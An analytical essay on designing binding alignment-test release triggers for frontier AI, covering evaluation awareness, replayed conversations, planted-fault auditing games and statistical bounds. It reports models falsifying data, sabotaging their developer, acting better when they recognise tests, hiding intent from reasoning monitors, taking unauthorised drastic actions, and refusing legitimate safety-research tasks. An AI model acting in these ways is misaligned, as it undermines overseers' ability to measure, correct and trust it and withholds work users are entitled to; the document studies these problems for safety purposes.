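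Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six environments. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, it did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

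Suppose that Astra recognised half of the runs in the research task as tests and behaved well in all of them. If recognition were unrelated to temptation, the measured misbehaviour rate of 0.17% would imply a real rate of 0.34%. In the worst case, Astra would have misbehaved in every run it recognised if it had not known it was being tested, and the real rate would be about 50%. Apollo's awareness figures are not specific to this task, so neither number is an estimate of Astra's real behaviour. But the test result is compatible with such a wide range of real rates that it should have little effect on a decision.

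OpenAI's simulation of real work is harder to dismiss. It used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then checked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

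| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a serious flag | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks with minor flags | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. It also mentioned being tested more often than Sol, and both models did so more often than the agents in the original conversations, whose rate was 0.76%. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, the difference in serious flags grew slightly, to about 57%. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the difference, though unstated awareness could.

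The monitor may also have flagged Astra less often partly because it missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. It judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's. For missed misbehaviour to account for the whole difference in flags, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That would be a very large loss, but OpenAI's tests did find a substantial decrease in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning.

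The simulation is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on the kind of work OpenAI's employees do. It is weaker evidence about how often Astra will misbehave with customers, and OpenAI warns against using it to measure that rate directly. A trigger that compares a model with its predecessor could use such a result. To use it in a trigger with a fixed cut-off, the developer would also have to know how many cases the monitor misses and how customers' tasks differ from employees' tasks.

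### How far realistic simulation closes the gap

Researchers often measure a test's realism by showing a model two transcripts, one from the test and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the model picks the test. If the model couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues raised this rate by having the auditor write several versions of each step, revise them using comments from a copy of the tested model, and keep the most convincing one.

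| Tested model | Win rate of standard audit | Win rate of revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models improved, but none came close to 50%. Running the tested model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation, also raised Sonnet 4.6's rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's rose only from 2% to 3%. Some of the remaining difference comes from the scenarios, since few real users ask an agent to sabotage a competitor. But when the researchers recreated 50 real coding tasks, neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%.

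Stated awareness fell much further than these figures suggest. With a more intensive version of the method, Claude Opus 4.7's rate of stated awareness fell from 19% to under 1%, while its realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. A developer that looked only at what the model wrote would conclude that the problem was solved, although Opus 4.7 could still identify most of the audits when asked.

Making the audits more realistic also changed which misbehaviour they found. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the standard audits made the harm obvious, but it complied more often when the requests were part of routine work. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Much of its earlier score had come from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator without permission, and the realistic audits no longer created the situations that had provoked them. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite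 research on Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero once the environments were more realistic and the testers nudged the model less. Realism can therefore reduce false positives as well as false negatives, and a developer that makes its tests more realistic should expect to move its cut-off.

When the researchers spent a similar amount of computing power on longer audits with repeated attempts, they found more concerning behaviour, but the transcripts were less realistic. They consider the longer audits more useful for current models, which rarely seem to game evaluations, and the realistic ones more useful if models start to do so more often.

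AISI has come closer to making tests that models can't tell from real use, but only for ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a detailed imitation of Claude Code and ran it on tasks based on their own institute's use of the product. The models they tested were close to chance at telling these runs from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the researchers used the same imitation to give models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still recognise the test.

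Souly and colleagues explain this by distinguishing an unrealistic environment from an unusual task. Better simulation can fix the environment, but a model may reasonably suspect any task it would rarely meet in real use. They argue that this matters less if the model later meets the same tasks in deployment, because it would be just as suspicious there and should behave similarly. Developers would find it difficult to check this in advance for the rare, high-stakes tasks that worry them most. AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models in the study, but acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

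Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem, because the tasks came from users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of the method OpenAI used for Astra. The new model is given the beginning of an anonymised conversation with an earlier model and writes the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, in tests with GPT-5 models the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of error would become more or less common.

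The realism win rate in the Astra simulation was 42.6%, which suggests that replays are much harder to recognise than invented scenarios. This rate is not directly comparable with the figures for whole audits, because only the final turn was new and the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Astra.

Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the original conversation affected how test-like a replay seemed, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A more basic limitation is that the conversations come from people using an older model. If the new model can work for days on its own, or if customers give it access they never gave its predecessor, the developer will have no conversations of that kind to replay until after the release.

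## Estimating a propensity test's error rates

The examples so far have assumed that test A catches 70% of unacceptable models and stops 20% of acceptable ones. To measure these rates, a developer would have to run the test on many models whose behaviour in real use is known and count the mistakes. No such collection exists for frontier models. Each developer releases only a few a year, every one differs from the last, and nobody has a complete record of how even a popular model has behaved. Developers can instead plant faults in models and see whether their tests find them, compare test results with what happens after release, or check whether repeated measurements agree.

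### Models with planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a game in which auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

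People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent uncovered the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with the test models and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

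The 88% result comes closest to what a trigger needs, because the agent also had to assess models without the fault. But it doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write many openings for the tested model to continue.

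These figures would be low sensitivities for a trigger in the worked example. At a 10% base rate and a 5% threshold, passing a test with a sensitivity of 35.5% could not justify release even if the test never raised a false alarm. With a sensitivity of 58%, a pass would justify release only if the false-positive rate were about 11% or less. Naming the exact fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a trigger that needs only suspicion might do better. AuditBench provides no false-positive rate, because every model in it has a planted fault and the investigator is not penalized for nine wrong guesses.

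Audits can produce false accusations. One tool in AuditBench steered the models towards honesty, and they often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a design better suited to measuring such errors, in which the researchers tell the auditor that the model may have no planted behaviour.

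Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of its release audit on a mix of faulty and benign models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models.

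Working alone, the automated agent caught only one of the three saboteurs. The other two left clear evidence in individual transcripts, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, but their average scores were no higher than the benign models'. A trigger based on the average would have missed both. A trigger that compared each model with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have caught all three, but it would probably have stopped the benign models too, because they also scored worse than the released model.

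Five models are too few to establish error rates. An audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one that flags 78% of benign models would still clear both 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a test's sensitivity is at least 70%, researchers would have to test at least nine faulty models and catch all of them. To show that its false-positive rate is at most 20%, they would have to test at least 14 benign models and clear all of them.

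Even a large collection would not settle whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training. Detection also depends on how researchers plant the fault. Averaged over all tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the faults in the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

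Planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined published models with planted faults and found that the training had often damaged them in other ways, such as making their conversation worse. Among 19 small models, the "logit lens", a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, found faults more readily in those that had kept more of their original abilities. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and the tool's success was 0.76. Results on planted faults may therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so a developer can't correct them just by subtracting a margin.

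The overall rate also depends on which faults the researchers choose to plant. In AuditBench, the chat-only investigator identified a concern for animals that led models to withhold information in 60 of 64 runs, but identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Its sensitivity would be about 94% if all natural faults were like the first and about 27% if all were like the second. Planted faults are therefore better for rejecting a test than for certifying one. A test that misses a model that openly sabotages its developer is unlikely to catch one that hides what it is doing.

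### Behaviour after release

A developer could wait to see how its models behave with customers, but it would learn only about the ones it released. In the worked example, the developer releases 750 of 1,000 models after test A, and 30 of them turn out to be unacceptable. That record would be the same whether the 250 held models were all acceptable or all unacceptable. If they were all acceptable, the test stopped 26% of the acceptable models and none of the unacceptable ones. If they were all unacceptable, it stopped 89% of the unacceptable models and none of the acceptable ones.

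This is selection bias, because the decision to hold a model determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A false negative can surface as an incident, but a false positive leaves nothing to observe except the effects of the delay. For example, OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra and plans to train its base model further. Even if the next version behaves well with customers, that will not show whether the held version would have been acceptable.

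Some false negatives never surface either, especially when the misbehaviour is a false report that the user believes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting error. Let C be the number of cases in which a system behaved well, U the number of failures that nobody has noticed, and p the share of those failures that an audit uncovers. The apparent success rate is then C / (C + pU), while the true rate is C / (C + U), so the apparent rate is too high by

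(1 − p)CU / ((C + pU)(C + U)).

In an invented example, a system behaves well in 900 cases and fails unnoticed in 100. If an audit uncovers 30% of those failures, the system appears to behave well 96.8% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The formula applies to audits that add the failures they find to those already known. An audit that samples only the hardest cases can make a system look worse than it is.

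Internal use can provide some evidence about held models. In AISI's case study on research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Souly and colleagues then met two refusals in their own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 would not format some text because it described test scenarios involving deception. In the other, it refused to help disguise evaluations as real use until a researcher explained in writing why the research mattered, and the Opus version refused even with the explanation. These cases show that the behaviour occurs outside tests, but to estimate how often it occurs, the researchers would also need to count the requests that the models accepted.

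A developer could also replay old customer conversations through a held model without exposing customers to it. If the developer did the same with every model it released, it could compare the replay results with each model's behaviour after release and learn how far to trust replays for held models.

### Agreement between graders, scenarios and laboratories

Repeating a measurement can reveal errors even when the true answer is unknown, because two conflicting results can't both be right about the same thing. The AISI case study shows several ways to repeat a measurement. It built each scenario from four parts: the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Changing one part at a time showed what affected the result.

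One evaluation used a language model as a grader to look for sabotage in transcripts, and it flagged a small share of them. When people reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts, every flag was a false alarm, usually because the tested model had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice. A trigger based on the grader alone would have counted them all as sabotage. The lack of confirmed sabotage also made the grader difficult to tune, and reviewing only flagged transcripts can't show how much sabotage the grader missed.

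Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, while a threat to replace the tested model made no overall difference. Refusals also depended on the wording of the AI auditor's instructions. The original instructions told the auditor to find misalignment, and the auditor sometimes made a harmless task sound dubious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about training the model to solve homework problems instead of helping students learn. When the researchers removed the pressure to find misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often but the Opus version refused slightly more often, so a developer could not correct for the wording by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

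The scoring rule can change the result just as much. The AI auditor could rewind a conversation and try again, so a single run often had several branches. Souly and colleagues reported separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average across branches. In a hypothetical example where a model misbehaves in 5% of branches and each run has four independent branches, its average rate is 5%, but it misbehaves at least once in 18.5% of runs. With a 10% cut-off, the model would pass under the average rule but be held under the any-branch rule.

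*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often two language models agreed on the range of a trait that a test question covers. One model wrote more than 8,000 questions, each for an intended range on a scale from −3 to +3. The second model judged each question's range without seeing the intended one. It matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This suggests that a precise cut-off on such a scale may depend on the labeller, though the comparison doesn't measure how any AI system behaves.

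Agreement figures can also be misleading when misbehaviour is rare. If two graders each flag 1% of transcripts at random, they will agree on about 98% of them. A more useful figure is how often they agree on transcripts that at least one of them flagged, which here is about 0.5%.

Laboratories can also check each other. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published their findings. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. But laboratories may disagree because they count different things as misbehaviour. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a draft from early 2024, notes that what counts as showing a propensity is more subjective than what counts as succeeding at a task, which makes results harder to replicate. This may partly explain why OpenAI and AISI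 reported such different rates of unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

Close agreement between laboratories is some evidence that the grading and wording are reliable, but it does not show that the test is valid. If every laboratory uses scenarios that the model recognises as tests, they may agree on a rate far from the one in real use.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of runs. Then n independent runs will all be clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

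(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Independent clean runs | 95% upper bound | Cases a day at that rate, with a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact form of this bound to certify systems trained by reinforcement learning. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a tool for counting records in large collections, uses a 90% version, 2.3/n. When a sample contains no matches, the tool lets an interface show "fewer than" the bound instead of zero. System cards could use the same wording, since "0%" after 300 runs is much weaker evidence of a low rate than "0%" after 50,000.

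A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 300 runs no longer rule out a rate of 1%. The closer the observed rate is to the cut-off, the more runs a developer needs. To show that the true rate was below 1%, it would need about 1,200 runs if it observed a rate of 0.5%, and more than 25,000 if it observed 0.9%.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles, so 50,000 runs without a flag are compatible with up to 120 cases a day instead of 60.

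Runs are rarely independent, which weakens the bound further. Suppose the 50,000 runs are 100 repetitions of each of 500 scenarios. If the scenario completely determines whether the model misbehaves, the repetitions add nothing. The developer has in effect 500 runs, and the bound is 0.6%. For partial dependence, statisticians use a rough correction:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 50,000 runs are worth about 4,600, and the bound rises from 60 cases a day to about 650. Different scenarios can also be correlated if the same model wrote them all or simulated the tools in the same way. New scenarios are usually worth more than additional repetitions of old ones.

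### Forecasting rare misbehaviour

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating how close the model came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that the model misbehaves on each prompt, for example by sampling many answers. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line,

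log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. By extending the line, they can predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper also tested whether system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options that gave it more power or protected it from being shut down. Its forecasts of how many system prompts would do so were typically off by a factor of about 11, while a simpler statistical model's were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

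That is a large improvement, but with a tenfold error, the true number could be 6 or 600 cases a day when the estimate is 60. The misalignment tests also used multiple-choice questions. The method corrects for a test's small size, but it assumes that test prompts come from the same mixture as real ones, so it does not correct for the test-deployment gap.

Another approach is to test a model altered to fail more often, and then correct for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) weights each failure by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. A failure that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often counts as one thousandth of a failure. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's important kinds of failure, even if it produces many others.

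Researchers can check such methods against a direct count when the failure is not too rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes one such count, of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce 80 failures, so even this check concerns a behaviour that a large developer would see many times a day.

None of these methods reliably predicts a failure that depends on circumstances absent from the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a rare type of case that makes up a share ε of all tasks. If ε is one in 100,000, a test with 1,000 tasks will probably contain no such case, but a million real tasks will contain about ten. The forecast is then based only on ordinary cases and can greatly underestimate the worst outcome.

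Testers can at least estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new type of failure. A standard method divides the number of failure types that appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If six types appeared once each in 3,000 runs, the chance is roughly 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this probability that remains valid even if testers keep checking it and stop whenever they like. The paper evaluates the bound in 1,000 simulated trials, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a known set of 4,961, so the true probability can be calculated. The bound would apply to real use only if a developer drew its tests from real use.

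### What a system card should report

Error rates should be reported with the counts behind them. Suppose a developer runs its test on 40 models with planted faults and flags 28, then runs it on 40 benign models and flags 8. These invented results match test A's rates, but the 95% interval is 53–83% for sensitivity and 9–36% for the false-positive rate. If sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval and the false-positive rate is at the top, a model that passes has a 7.4% chance of being unacceptable at a 10% base rate, which is above the 5% threshold. So even 80 reference models would be too few to establish whether a pass justifies release.

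The system card should also describe how the developer planted the faults, whether the auditors knew that some models were benign, and which faults the test missed. For the new model's result, it should give the following details, shown here with invented entries.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and scoring rule | Takes an action the user has forbidden, in any branch of a run |
| Size of the test | 500 scenarios, 100 runs each |
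| Result | No flagged runs; upper bound 0.065%, allowing for correlation within scenarios |
| Grader errors | Missed 6 of 60 known cases; flagged 2 of 200 honest runs |
| Effect of rewording | Highest rate with any alternative wording: 0.4% |
| Outside replication | One laboratory, same definition: 0.2% |
| Estimated rate in real use | 0.01–0.5%, from replayed conversations |

The upper bound of 0.065% in this example is lower than the rates found with other wording and by the outside laboratory. It accounts only for sampling error under one set of conditions, so the developer should not present it as a limit on misbehaviour in real use.

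Finally, the card should list how the test's earlier verdicts turned out. For each released model, the developer can report the misbehaviour it later found and how hard it looked. For each held model, the developer should enter "unknown" rather than count the hold as a success, unless it has separate evidence.

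## Writing a binding trigger

A developer's advance commitment that "we will not release a model that fails an alignment test" leaves open which tests count, whether one failure is enough, what to do with an inconclusive result and who may set the rule aside. Each choice changes how often the trigger stops an acceptable model or passes an unacceptable one. Once the rule is binding, people also have a reason to improve the test result without improving the model.

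### Combining tests

Large developers run many alignment tests on each model. If an alarm from any one of them triggers a hold, the chance of wrongly holding an acceptable model rises quickly with the number of tests. With 40 independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, an acceptable model has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of passing them all, and so about an 87% chance of being held. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower. If all 40 tests always agreed, it would be 5%.

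The drafter could raise the cut-off on every test. To bring the overall false-positive rate down to 20%, the same as test A's, each of the 40 tests could flag only about 0.56% of acceptable models. If each test separates good models from bad ones as well as test A does, with scores that follow the same bell curves, it would catch only 12% of the models with the fault it tests for at this higher cut-off. A model with a single fault would then trigger a hold 29% of the time, compared with 20% for a model with no faults.

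Another option is to hold the model only if at least four of the original 40 tests raise an alarm, which gives a false-positive rate of about 14%. This works well for a fault that affects many tests at once. But if a model always fails the test for deceiving users and is acceptable in every other respect, the developer would hold it only if at least three other tests gave false alarms, which would happen just 31% of the time.

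A drafter worried about particular behaviours should therefore choose a few tests that can each trigger a hold alone, and use the rest to decide what to investigate. Five such tests with a false-positive rate of 5% each would stop 23% of acceptable models, if their errors were independent.

### Requiring confirmation

Requiring a second failure before stopping a release reduces false positives, but it also lets more unacceptable models through. Suppose the developer has two copies of test A that make independent errors, each with 70% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate. If both must flag a model to stop its release, the sensitivity falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If either is enough, an unacceptable model gets through only when both copies miss it, so the sensitivity rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%, and the false-positive rate rises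 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Expected cost, 10% base rate | Expected cost, 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A once | 70% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Both copies must fire | 49% | 4% | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Either copy is enough | 91% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.39 |

At a 10% base rate, requiring confirmation is the worst of the three rules, with an error cost even higher than the 0.90 from holding every model. A model that passes under this rule has a 5.6% chance of being unacceptable, above the 5% threshold. At a 2% base rate, confirmation is the best of the three. Four in five alarms are still false, compared with 14 in 15 for a single copy of test A. Confirmation therefore makes sense when unacceptable models are rare, or when a mistaken release is not much worse than a mistaken hold. At a 10% base rate, a mistaken release would have to be less than about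 seven times as bad.

These gains shrink if the two copies share a flaw. Suppose that 20% of unacceptable models recognise the scenario as a test and always behave well in it, and that test A catches enough of the others to keep its overall sensitivity at 70%. A second copy can catch a model that the first missed by luck, but never one that recognises the scenario. If failing either copy is enough to trigger the hold, sensitivity rises only to 79%, rather than 91%.

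The same thing happens with false positives. If 15% of acceptable models treat the scenario as fiction and fail it every time, requiring both copies to fire lowers the false-positive rate from 20% to 15%, not to the 4% that independent errors would give.

The second test should therefore be of a different kind. After a failure in an invented scenario, the developer could replay real customer conversations, which are harder for models to recognise as a test, or have people read the transcripts. But if none of the conversations resembles the scenario that the model failed, a replay without failures is not a good reason to lift the hold.

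### Who has to prove what

Many results will be inconclusive, so the rule needs a default. Suppose the developer decides that a model may exceed its authorisation in at most 1% of runs. The developer could hold the model only if the tests show that the rate is above 1%, meaning the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the limit. Or it could hold the model until the tests show that the rate is below 1%, meaning the upper end is below the limit.

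| Failures | 95% interval | Hold only if shown unsafe | Hold until shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 runs | 1.2–3.1% | Hold | Hold |
| 6 in 300 runs | 0.7–4.3% | Release | Hold |
| 5 in 1,000 runs | 0.2–1.2% | Release | Hold |
| 20 in 5,000 runs | 0.2–0.6% | Release | Release |

If a hold applies only when tests show that a model is unsafe, the developer benefits from testing less. Six failures in 300 runs is twice a permitted rate of 1%, but the developer may still release the model because a model within the limit could fail that often by chance. With only ten runs, it takes two failures to show that the rate is above 1%, and a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has only about a 9% chance of failing at least twice.

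If the tests have to show that a model is safe, the developer benefits from testing more. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but 1,000 runs would fail to show this about 74% of the time, and the developer would mistakenly hold the model. With 5,000 runs, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

The 5% that a 95% interval leaves out is unrelated to the 5% decision threshold in the worked example. The interval doesn't account for the base rate or for how bad each of the two mistakes would be, so 95% is only a convention and a drafter may need a different level. The interval also covers only sampling error, not the gap between testing and deployment.

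To show that a model is safe, the developer therefore needs an argument that connects its tests to real use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

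Under the safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September 2026, a frontier reinforcement learning run would stop unless someone made such an argument for it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the argument and each could veto the run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

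OpenAI had already required evidence of safety in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It applies the same principle to alarms during training. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they instead had to prove the alarm was real, the activity would continue while they investigated.

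A safety case leaves much more room for argument than a confidence interval does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not commit catastrophic sabotage. The argument could combine monitoring, limits on the model's access, evidence that the model is incapable of undetected sabotage, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive. A developer could therefore argue that good monitoring makes up for a bad propensity result. The developer would sometimes be right, but Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment.

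### What happens to a test once it can stop a release

A developer can get a better result by training the model against the test, choosing an easier test, rerunning the test until the model passes, or changing the limit. Even an honest developer can do any of these, because engineers naturally try to fix whatever is delaying a release, and the failed test is what they can see.

**Training against the test.** If a model fails a test because it lies about a broken search tool, the developer can train it on similar scenarios until it stops. The model may have become more honest, or it may only have learned not to lie about broken search tools. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the developer keeps out of training.

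OpenAI did something similar for capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the answers might have been in the training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did far better than its predecessor, so memorised answers cannot explain its whole lead.

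A held-out test is less convincing for propensities, because a model can recognise a new scenario as a test. Twenty scenarios would also be far too few, since a clean result on 20 independent runs is compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of almost 14%. The test also becomes less informative each time a model fails and the developer retrains it, because the developer learns something about what the test contains.

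The training can also spoil the evidence that testers use to interpret a result. If automated graders reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from these graders.

**Choosing lenient tests.** A developer that writes its own tests can leave out the scenarios its model handles badly. Outside evaluators can choose harder scenarios, or at least point out what is missing. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which someone would need to check before relying on a trigger.

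This remedy is limited because the developer usually decides what the outsiders may see. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's alignment work covers one large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Apollo may publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

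Apollo can at least explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. A binding rule could go further by treating any question evaluators were not allowed to investigate as unanswered. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, secrecy would then count against release.

Allowing a developer to retest until a model passes makes the release of an unacceptable model more likely. Such a model passes test A 30% of the time on a single attempt. If the developer may repeat the test after each failure and release the model as soon as it passes, and the attempts are independent, an unacceptable model will pass 51% of the time with two attempts, 66% with three and 83% with five. Allowing one retest is the same as requiring two copies of the test to fire before the hold applies. In the worked example, even one retest makes a pass too weak as evidence to justify release.

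The drafter can fix the number of attempts and require the developer to publish all of them. But the developer could make a small change to the model and claim that it is a new one. OpenAI's plan to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model raises this problem, so a rule would have to specify whether the count restarts for the next version. It should restart if the training has removed the fault. The rule could count attempts by base model and require tests of each new version on scenarios that nobody used to correct the last one. However, a strict limit on attempts can keep an acceptable model on hold after an unlucky result.

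**Redefining the limit.** A company that controls its own rule can change what the rule means. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said a statement in the model's safety report had only clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. Ambiguous rules need clarifying, but when a company publishes a clarification alongside the model it affects, outsiders can't easily tell it from an exception made for that model.

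If the developer has to publish its reasons for each change, critics can at least examine them, but a company can publish plausible reasons and release the model the same day. Delaying changes would help more, for instance by applying them only to models whose training has not yet begun. The drawback is that the developer would have to keep a bad limit for months, even one that was too lenient.

### Rules and judgement

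A binding rule is most useful when a company is under pressure to release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that David Robinson, a safety lead who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, complained after resigning that the company worked in "perpetual sprints". People working at that pace may find it easy to convince themselves that a bad result is a false alarm, and they have less to argue about if they agreed on the cut-off months earlier.

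If a company publishes its rule and results, outsiders can also check whether it followed the rule, but not whether it used good judgement. OpenAI published no cut-off, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2.

The main argument for judgement is that people can use evidence that nobody thought of when writing the rule. For example, a rule based on average scores would have released two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's audit experiment, but the researcher who read the transcripts identified all three.

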